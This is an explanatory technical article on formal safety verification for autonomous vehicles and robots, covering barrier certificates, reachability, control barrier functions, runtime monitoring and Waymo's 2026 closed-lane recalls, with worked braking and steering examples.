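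Even with hard braking, no vehicle can guarantee that nobody will ever hit it. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) therefore aim for *legal safety*, meaning the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. This assumption shrinks the predicted sets, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who runs a red light. Althoff said the safety layer prevented accidents in simulation without any loss of driving performance (Technical University of Munich, TUM, 2020).

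The most recent system in this line, *SanDRA*, uses two kinds of prediction. It determines which states the car must avoid from sets containing every behaviour that the rules allow. It uses each vehicle's most likely trajectory only to exclude states that would break a traffic rule, such as following too closely. If that trajectory is wrong, the car may break a rule, but the collision check still holds. The software goes through the language model's proposed manoeuvres in order and takes the first one it can verify.

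Some of the set computation can also happen before the drive. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) work with motion planners that have millions of neurons, far more than the few hundred that verification tools can handle. They train a small neural controller to follow trajectories sampled from the large planner, compute reach sets for the small controller, and store the verified trajectories in a library for use at run time. They tested the method in simulation on ground robots and quadcopters, and on one real wheeled robot.

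### Learning a safety function for changing conditions

Set propagation checks a particular plan, whereas *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* determines whether any plan could still keep the car safe. It computes a *value function* V(x), the smallest distance to an obstacle that the car will ever reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on. The car can still avoid a collision if V is positive, but not if V is negative.

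For a car that approaches a stationary van and brakes at up to 5 m/s², the value function is

V = gap − v²/10,

since v²/10 is the braking distance. At 10 m/s and a gap of 8 metres, V is −2. The car has not hit the van yet, but no amount of braking can prevent a collision.

For most systems, the software has to find V by solving a differential equation. For unlimited time, the equation is

min { max over u of (∇V · f), l − V } = 0,

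where u is the control and l is the current distance to the obstacle. The first term is the rate at which V changes under the best control. In the braking example, that rate is −v + (v/5)·a when the car brakes at a, which is zero at full braking. The second term is v²/10, which is never negative. The smaller of the two is therefore always zero, as the equation requires. If there are disturbances, the equation also takes the worst one into account.

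The usual solvers store V on a grid of states. With 50 points per variable, the grid has 125,000 points for three variables and almost 16 billion for six. These solvers are therefore limited to about six variables, and even small problems can take seconds or minutes.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, train a neural network to represent V instead of computing it on a grid. During training, they sample random states and times and penalise the network wherever it violates the differential equation or its boundary condition.

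The network also takes inputs for conditions that might change during operation, such as wind strength or obstacle size. Mathematically, each condition is an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. In the braking example, the extra input is the maximum braking rate a, and the function becomes V = gap − v²/(2a). At 10 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, V is 10 on a dry road, where a = 5, and about −13 on ice, where a = 1.5. When the road changes, the car only needs to evaluate the same function with the new value of a.

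In one simulation, one vehicle chased another until a fault halved the fleeing vehicle's maximum turn rate. The fleeing vehicle started to evade at once and narrowly escaped when it used the updated value function, but it reacted too late and collided when it used the original. The network took 75 minutes to train on a single graphics card. The largest example has three vehicles, with nine state variables and three adjustable collision distances, for a total of 12 dimensions.

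Borquez and colleagues provide no formal guarantee for these networks, and nothing checks the networks' output at run time. If the true value is slightly negative but the network returns a slightly positive one, the car treats the state as safe even though it can no longer avoid failure.

The same technique can predict where other drivers may go. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022), the extra inputs are the limits on another driver's likely steering and acceleration. If that driver behaves unexpectedly, the software lowers its confidence in the prediction and widens those limits. In a simulated U-turn, this let the automated car detect a possible collision two seconds earlier. However, the method discards the least likely actions, so its predictions do not cover everything the driver could do.

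In *Meta-Learning-Based Adaptive Stability Certificates for Dynamical Systems*, Jena, Kalathil and Xie (2024) train a function that adapts into a new Lyapunov function when a system's parameters change. This function is used to assess whether the system settles down, but not whether it avoids obstacles.

### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

A barrier certificate leads to a yes-or-no decision about one proposed action. A *control barrier function* can also be used to find the smallest change that makes a command acceptable. This function, h, has the opposite sign to B, so it is zero or positive at safe states. At every moment, the filter requires

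dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Like the exponential condition described earlier, this lets h fall towards zero but not below it. Among all the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's original command. For many vehicles, dh/dt is linear in the command, so the choice is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers can solve hundreds of times a second.

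For the braking car, let h = gap − v²/10 and γ = 1 per second. The condition becomes

a ≥ 5·(1 − h/v).

At 10 m/s and a gap of 25 metres, h is 15 and the right-hand side is negative, so the car can drive on unchanged. At a gap of 12 metres, h is 2 and the filter makes the car brake at 4 m/s². The loop with the meta-network would instead reject a plan to continue at 10 m/s for two seconds from that gap.

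The condition never requires braking harder than 5 m/s² while h is zero or more, so the car can always comply. This is the main advantage of using a Hamilton–Jacobi value function as h. If h were just the gap, dh/dt would equal −v, which does not depend on braking, so no braking command could satisfy the condition directly.

A filter does not plan ahead, so if the main controller keeps steering towards an obstacle, the vehicle can remain safe but get stuck behind it. The guarantee also requires a valid h, which is hard to find for a new arrangement of obstacles.

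### Generating a safety function from each observation

*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The robot's sensors produce a 6-by-6-metre map of its surroundings, and the software computes the distance from each point on the map to the nearest obstacle. The hypernetwork uses these distances to generate the weights of a small second network, which helps to compute h for any state. The hypernetwork runs only when a new map arrives, up to 20 times a second. The small network is fast enough for the filter to use 200 times a second.

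The meta-network also generates a function, but it returns only ten coefficients and does not take the obstacles as input. The hypernetwork takes the obstacles as input and generates about 3,600 weights. This makes h much more flexible, but also much harder for a solver to check in the 0.05 seconds before the next map can arrive.

Derajić and colleagues build one guarantee into the design. They write

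h = d − r,

where d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and r is the output of the small network. The final layer can only produce positive numbers, so h is always less than d. A state inside an observed obstacle has a negative d and therefore a negative h, however badly the network performs.

The guarantee does not extend to states near an obstacle. In the braking example, d is the gap and r should equal the braking distance, v²/10, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the network returns 6 instead, h is 2 at a gap of 8 metres, and the filter treats the state as safe even though the car can no longer stop in time.

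To train the hypernetwork for a ground robot, Derajić and colleagues collected 2,500 maps in a simulated warehouse, then flipped and rotated them to make 20,000. A conventional solver took 1.2 hours to compute the value functions for all the maps, and training took another half hour. For a quadcopter with four state variables, computing the value functions took 16.3 hours and training took 2.9 hours.

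On a real ground robot that could steer but not brake, the filter succeeded in all ten runs, while three planners without a filter succeeded in two, four and seven out of ten. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. A version of the filter without the built-in guarantee also succeeded in all ten runs, so this test does not show that the guarantee improved safety.

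The researchers tested generalisation in simulation with the quadcopter. The training obstacles were all cylinders with a radius of 0.5 metres, while the test obstacles had radii from 0.2 to 1 metre. Over 200 scenarios, the learned filters handled the change better than a conventional filter tuned by hand for the original obstacles. The test went only modestly beyond the training conditions, because the obstacles changed in size but not in shape.

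### The 2026 extensions

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) examines what happens when a new map reveals an obstacle. When the obstacle first appears, the robot has to be far enough away to avoid it. The ground robot can see 3 metres in each direction and moves 5 centimetres between maps, so a new obstacle at the edge of the map is at least 2.95 metres away. Turning away from a flat wall takes about 2 metres, which leaves a margin of roughly a metre. However, an inside corner can take more room, and an obstacle that emerges from behind a shelf may be much closer.

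The original method assumes that obstacles do not move. For moving obstacles, Derajić trains a network on one robot and one obstacle, with limits on how the obstacle can move. At run time, the software evaluates this network for each obstacle and combines the results into a smooth approximation of their minimum. The number of obstacles can therefore change without retraining.

However, a robot may be able to avoid each of two obstacles separately but not both together. If a pedestrian on the left forces it to swerve right and one on the right forces it to swerve left, the value for each pedestrian can be positive even though a collision is unavoidable.

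Derajić also trains the network without a grid. For many vehicles, the best control at any moment is an extreme, such as full braking or full steering to one side. The software searches through sequences of these extremes to estimate the value of each training state. This extended the method to systems with up to 13 state variables. Across 15 test systems, on average fewer than 1.2% of the states that the network classified as safe were unsafe. The number of combinations of extremes doubles with each additional control, so six controls give 64.

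This method still learns one fixed function instead of generating a new one from each map. Derajić combined it with the approach for moving obstacles and tested the combination on a delivery robot, which avoided pedestrians in all ten trials. But the estimated safety value briefly fell below zero as the pedestrians passed, and the robot relied on an extra margin of 5 centimetres around itself and each pedestrian.

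The filters also use a relaxed version of their condition, so that the solver returns a command even when none meets the original condition. Derajić notes that a formal guarantee would also require proving that every state the network classifies as safe is in fact safe.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What is proved | What is learned or assumed | Run-time cost | Largest system shown | New obstacles |
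|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-network with solver | The action is safe inside the working region | The network only proposes the certificate | Under 0.7 s per check | 3 states | The solver checks them, but the network does not adapt to them |
| Real-time reachability | The fixed command is safe for one second | Other cars keep their velocity; the fallback is unverified | About 10 ms on average | 4 states | The next check includes them |
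| Fail-safe trajectories | The vehicle causes no collision | Others obey the traffic rules | About 10 ms for prediction alone | Full-size car in traffic | Sets cover their possible motion, and a fail-safe plan is ready |
| Parameter-conditioned value function | Nothing | The whole function | One network evaluation | 9 states and 3 parameters | Only those that the parameters can describe |
| ORN-CBF | No observed obstacle counts as safe space | The extra distance needed to avoid a collision | Filter runs at 200 Hz | 4 states | Each map produces a new function, for static obstacles only |
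| 2026 extensions | No modelled obstacle counts as safe space | The extra distance, and limits on obstacle motion | Filter runs at several hundred Hz | 13 states, with a fixed function | The software adds moving obstacles one by one |

The published times suggest that direct reachability could be faster than the meta-network for a simple car, but the tests used different computers, models, speeds and horizons. Abate and colleagues compared their method only with FOSSIL, not with any online reachability tool, so their results don't show which approach is faster or raises fewer false alarms on the same car.

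## Where the model and the road differ

All the proofs compared above are about a model. A real car may not move exactly as f describes, may start outside the initial set, or may meet an obstacle that the unsafe set doesn't include.

### What the equations leave out

In the three-state model, the car always moves in the direction it points. Real tyres slip, so the two directions can differ. At 10 m/s, a slip of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) moves the car sideways at 0.5 m/s, the same as a heading error of that size. Cornering and braking also share a limited amount of grip. A turn at 10 m/s and 0.125 radians per second uses 1.25 m/s² of grip. On ice that allows 1.5 m/s² in total, this leaves about 0.83 m/s² for braking.

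The steering and brakes also respond late. Suppose a car driving straight at 10 m/s receives a command to turn at 0.125 radians per second. In the model it moves 2.49 metres sideways in two seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds it moves only 2.02 metres, so it passes 47 centimetres closer to whatever it is steering around.

| Difference | Part of the safety problem that is wrong | Symptom at run time |
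|---|---|---|
| Tyre slip | Dynamics | The car runs wide in bends, and its direction of travel differs from its heading |
| Actuator delay | Dynamics | Errors begin at each change of command |
| Wind | Dynamics | The car drifts to the same side whichever way it steers |
| Other drivers | Unsafe set | A vehicle enters space that the certificate treated as free |
| Error in locating an obstacle | Unsafe set | The obstacle jumps between one measurement and the next |
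| Error in locating the car | Initial set | Often none, until the position estimate jumps |

An error in the car's own position is the hardest to notice, because B can have a safe value at the measured position when the car is somewhere else. The error is harmless if the same sensor measures the obstacle's position relative to the car, because the distance between them is still correct. If the obstacle's position comes from a stored map, the full error carries over into the calculated distance.

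Abate distinguishes uncertainty that more information can reduce, such as the grip of a particular road, from disturbances that observation cannot remove, such as the next gust of wind.

### Allowing for every disturbance up to a limit

A *robust* certificate covers a whole range of disturbances. The dynamics become dx/dt = f(x) + d, where d can be any vector of length at most δ and can change at any moment. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets stay the same. The third condition now requires the Lie derivative to be negative for every allowed d wherever B = 0. The worst disturbance pushes in the direction in which B rises fastest, so this is the same as requiring

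∇B·f + δ|∇B| < 0.

Take the first linear system, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2y, with B = x² + y² − r². Without a disturbance, the Lie derivative is −2x² − 4y², as before, which equals −2r² − 2y² on the circle B = 0. The gradient is (2x, 2y), with length 2r. The worst-case rate is therefore

−2r² − 2y² + 2δr ≤ −2r(r − δ),

which is negative whenever δ < r. The limit is exact for this circle. At the point (r, 0), a push of size r to the right cancels the system's own motion, and a stronger push carries the state out.

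With the initial box from the first section and the unsafe set x ≥ 1.5, r must be at least √2 to contain the box and less than 1.5 to avoid the unsafe set. The disc of radius √2 therefore tolerates disturbances up to about 1.41, and one of radius 1.49 tolerates almost 1.49. No certificate of any shape could cover disturbances above 1.5, because a constant disturbance of that size drives x past 1.5.

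Robustness requires a bigger trade-off for the car. The straight-driving certificate y² − (1.06 + 0.06x)² tolerates an extra sideways drift of just under 0.1 m/s, a fifth of the drift a three-degree slip produces. The function y² − (1.11 + 0.11x)² covers that slip in a wider working region. But at x = 21 it requires 3.42 metres of clear road on each side, up from 2.32, even though the slipping car gets no further than about 3 metres to the side.

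At run time, only the boundary query changes. If each component of the disturbance has its own limit, the software adds δ₁|∂B/∂x| + δ₂|∂B/∂y| + δ₃|∂B/∂θ| to the Lie derivative, which accounts for the disturbance without giving the solver extra variables. Abate and colleagues' meta-network was trained on certificates that did not have to pass this stricter test, so it would probably need new training examples.

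Treating actuator delay as a disturbance is overly conservative, because the gap between the old and new turn rates can be as large as the turn rate itself. A better method is to predict the car's motion under the old command and place the initial box where the car will be when the new command takes effect.

Someone still has to choose the bound δ. If a gust exceeds δ, the proof no longer holds, but a larger δ causes more false alarms. Engineers can reduce the part of δ that covers unknown friction by measuring the road, but they can't reduce the part that covers gusts this way.

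### Bounding the probability of failure

Wind has no firm upper limit, so for some systems a bound on the probability of failure is more useful than a worst case. A probabilistic certificate is a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The expected value of B after the next step must be at most its current value, a requirement that replaces the Lie derivative condition. The values of B over time then form a *supermartingale*.

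The chance of ever reaching a state with B ≥ 1 is then at most B(x₀), the value at the start. If we stop the system the first time B reaches 1, and p is the chance that this happens, then the expected value of B at the end is at least p, because B is at least 1 in those cases and never negative in the others. The expected value never grows, so it is also at most B(x₀), and therefore p is at most B(x₀). Abate lists inequalities of this type as the basis for certificates of probabilistic safety.

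Suppose a car is 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane, and the barriers are 2 metres from the centre. Each second, either the steering halves the car's distance e from the centre, with probability ¾, or a gust multiplies it by 1.5, with probability ¼. If the certificate is B = e/2, its expected next value is 0.75B, so it is valid and the chance of ever hitting a barrier is at most 10%. If B = (e/2)³, the expected next value is 0.94B, so this certificate is also valid, and it lowers the bound to 0.1%. B = (e/2)⁴ is not a valid certificate, because its expected value grows.

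The tighter bound depends more on the assumed wind. If gusts come half the time, the cube's expected value grows by 75% a second and its 0.1% bound no longer holds. The 10% bound still holds, because the expected value of e/2 stays constant. Real gusts also come in clusters, but the calculation is valid only if the stated probabilities hold at every step, whatever has happened before.

Small probabilities also add up. If each of the 1,800 actions in an hour had a 0.1% bound, the bounds would add up to 1.8, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the hourly bound below 1%, each action would need a bound of about 6 in a million.

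### Certificates from data

Sometimes nobody can write down f. Abate gives the example of AI components, whose inputs and outputs engineers can record but whose internal rules they don't know. Engineers can still test a candidate certificate on recorded motion, but they need an extra assumption to extend the result to unrecorded states.

One option is to assume that the Lie derivative changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If every state in the working region lies within a distance s of a sample, and the Lie derivative is below −Ls at every sample, then it is negative everywhere in the region. Data cannot confirm that the assumed L is large enough, although they can reveal that it is too small. The method also needs many samples. With three state variables, halving the spacing takes eight times as many.

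The other option is statistical testing, in which engineers fix a candidate certificate and then record N independent trajectories. If more than a fraction ε of all trajectories violated the certificate, the chance of seeing no violations in the sample would be less than (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1%, this bound falls below one in a million at N = 1,375. So if none of 1,375 recorded trajectories violates the certificate, engineers can state with 99.9999% confidence that at most 1% of all trajectories do.

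One in a million is the chance that the sample was misleading. The violation rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 18 violations an hour if each trajectory is a two-second step. The calculation also assumes that the test trajectories come from the same distribution as the real ones, so data recorded on dry roads in summer don't support the same claim about winter driving.

More trajectories are needed if the same ones were also used to choose the certificate, because the search may have fitted the coefficients to that sample. A standard bound for convex searches is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n), where β is the accepted chance of a misleading sample and n is the number of coefficients. The car's quadratic has ten coefficients, so the bound gives about 4,800 trajectories instead of 1,375.

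### Monitoring a certificate while the system runs

Data can also reveal a bad certificate while the system is moving. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) study systems that they can run and observe but whose dynamics are unknown. One neural network controls the system, and another serves as its certificate. The certificate h has the opposite sign to B, so it should be zero or more at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state. Its third condition is the filter's rule from the previous section with γ = 1: dh/dt ≥ −h wherever h ≥ 0.

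The certificate monitor observes the state every 0.1 seconds. It issues a warning if the state is unsafe, if h is negative, or if h is falling faster than the third condition allows. To estimate dh/dt, it divides the change in h between two observations by the time between them.

This estimate is slightly off, by at most half the interval multiplied by the fastest rate at which dh/dt can change. For the disc x² + y² − 2 and the first linear system, the true Lie derivative at (1, 0) is −2, while the estimate over 0.1 seconds is −1.81. Calculating the maximum error requires limits on f, which engineers would have to assume because f is unknown in this setting.

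A failing certificate condition can give warning well before a collision. Suppose the braking car is 12 metres from the van at 10 m/s, and its certificate is h = gap − v²/10, which is based on a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². The driver brakes fully, but the road is wet and the car slows at only 3 m/s².

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | h has fallen from 2 to 1.61, faster than the third condition allows |
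| 0.54 s | h becomes negative |
| 1.57 s | The car hits the van |

The certificate monitor detects the problem almost 1.5 seconds before impact, whereas a monitor that only checked for unsafe states would detect it at impact. The earlier warning still comes too late for the car to stop, which would take 16.7 metres, but the car may be able to swerve.

Yu and colleagues also built a predictive monitor. It separately estimates how soon the system could reach the unsafe set, h could become negative, and the third condition could fail. For each estimate, it treats the vehicle as a point with limited acceleration and searches for the accelerations that would cause the event soonest. The search is approximate, so it can miss those accelerations and overestimate the time left.

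The monitor should warn when one of these times falls below a threshold that the user sets. The paper's formal definition reverses the inequality, but this is probably a misprint, since the highest thresholds produced the most warnings in the tests.

#### Repairing the networks

Yu and colleagues also use the warnings to retrain both networks. They run the system from many random starting states and train on every state that triggers a warning. As in FOSSIL, the loss penalises violations of the three conditions. If the controller already works well, they can leave it fixed and retrain only the certificate.

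The main experiment simulates a delivery drone with eight state variables flying through a city among 1,024 other drones. The original networks had been trained with an existing tool, SABLAS. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and averaged the results over 50 further runs. The baseline in the table adds only the unsafe states to the training data and ignores the certificate. The numbers in brackets are the thresholds for the predictive monitor's three times.

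| Method | Violations found | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time the third condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Baseline | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive (0, 0, −1) | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Predictive (0, 1, −5) | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
| Predictive (2, 2, 0) | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

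In a two-minute flight, the original drone would spend about 7 seconds in the unsafe set. After repair with the certificate monitor, it would spend about 1 second there, compared with 4 seconds for the baseline. Monitoring the certificate therefore gave more useful training data than monitoring collisions alone, even though it produced fewer examples. The differences between the monitors are too small to rank them.

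However, the repaired function is not a valid certificate. The drone was in the unsafe set 0.87% of the time, yet h was non-negative practically all the time. So h must have been non-negative at some unsafe states, which breaks the second condition. The third condition also failed about 9% of the time.

In another simulation, a ship with six state variables moves along a river among 32 other ships. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues repaired only the certificate. They monitored 15,000 runs in one round of repair and 20,000 in another, and the number of violations fell. For the drone, they also repaired a Lyapunov function, which should decrease throughout the flight. After 25,000 monitored runs, it decreased 91% of the time, up from 83%.

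There is less evidence for early warning. Yu and colleagues plot the predictive monitor's estimates for individual runs, in which the estimated time until h < 0 reaches zero before the estimated time until the system enters the unsafe set. They do not report how often such warnings are false or how much time they usually leave.

The repair carries no guarantee either, because it ends when the monitor finds no more violations in a finite number of runs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could make a controller worse, although they never observed this. They recommend the method for controllers that already stay safe at least 90% of the time.

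In the loop with the meta-network, a solver has already proved the certificate in the model, so a monitor would instead test the proof's assumptions. If the measured value of B becomes positive while the car is still in the working region, at least one assumption about the dynamics, the initial set or the measurement must be wrong. The car could then switch to its fallback without waiting for the step to end. Evaluating a quadratic takes almost no time, so the software could check B at every new measurement.

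### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who tampers with the meta-network can stop the car but cannot make a false certificate pass a sound check. For example, if the network returns B = 1 for every problem, B is positive on the initial set, so every check fails. Coefficients that take the solver a long time to check would have a similar effect. A subtler attack would make the network fail only at a chosen place, such as a level crossing, where a stop is dangerous.

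This protection holds only if the trusted components around the network work correctly. If the solver has a bug, an attacker who controls the coefficients can search for values that trigger it.

False sensor data are more dangerous, because they change the problem the solver receives. Suppose the car drives straight between barriers at |y| ≥ 2.5, and its software measures a position centred on y = 0. The certificate y² − (1.06 + 0.06x)² passes, and the proof is correct for that measured position. But if a false satellite signal has shifted the measurement by 2 metres, the car is really centred on y = 2 and may hit the barrier as it drives straight ahead.

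An attacker who alters obstacle data can add a false obstacle to the unsafe set, which makes the car stop for nothing, or remove a real one, which lets the car drive into it with a valid certificate. If the car has several independent sensors, the software can treat every obstacle that any of them reports as unsafe, and use an initial set that contains every sensor's estimate of the car's position. One uncompromised sensor is then enough to keep the sets correct, although an attacker who controls another can still cause false alarms.

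### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The unsafe set can also be wrong without any attack. In November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury.

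The published accounts do not establish the cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances". Waymo was still working on a remedy.

More is known about similar incidents in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed these entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

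Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a more appropriate priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The autumn incidents happened after this update. It may not have covered the new situations, or a different fault may have caused the incidents.

None of these accounts says that Waymo's cars use barrier certificates, so the idea of an unsafe set applies to them only by analogy. By that analogy, the unsafe set was described incorrectly in Phoenix. If the software does not recognise a closure, the closed road is missing from the unsafe set, and a solver would correctly certify a route into it. Waymo's wording about May allows two readings. If the software recognised the closure but ranked another hazard above it, the description was right and the decision was wrong. A barrier certificate would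 not allow that ranking, because its second condition applies to every unsafe state equally. Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether the unsafe set was described correctly in November.

A closed lane is difficult to describe because most of it is empty road. Suppose cones stand 12 metres apart along its edge. If the software adds a 2.5-metre margin around each cone, as it does for other obstacles, a 7-metre gap remains between cones, and a route through that gap can pass the certificate check. To exclude that route, the software has to treat the row of cones as a continuous boundary.

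California's order also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The road ahead of the patrol car may be clear, so a sensor that detects only objects would find nothing there to avoid. The unsafe set would still have to include that stretch of road, because the weaving means that other cars must stay behind the patrol car.

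NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. A certificate requires such a lane to be classified as either safe or unsafe, so engineers have to decide how likely the danger must be before the lane counts as unsafe. Water can also make a car lose control, and then the model of the car's dynamics is wrong too.

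Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. Software that rebuilt its unsafe set from the latest sensor view alone would lose an instruction to stop as soon as a truck hid the officer. To avoid this, the software would have to keep that part of the road in the unsafe set until it had evidence that the instruction no longer applied.
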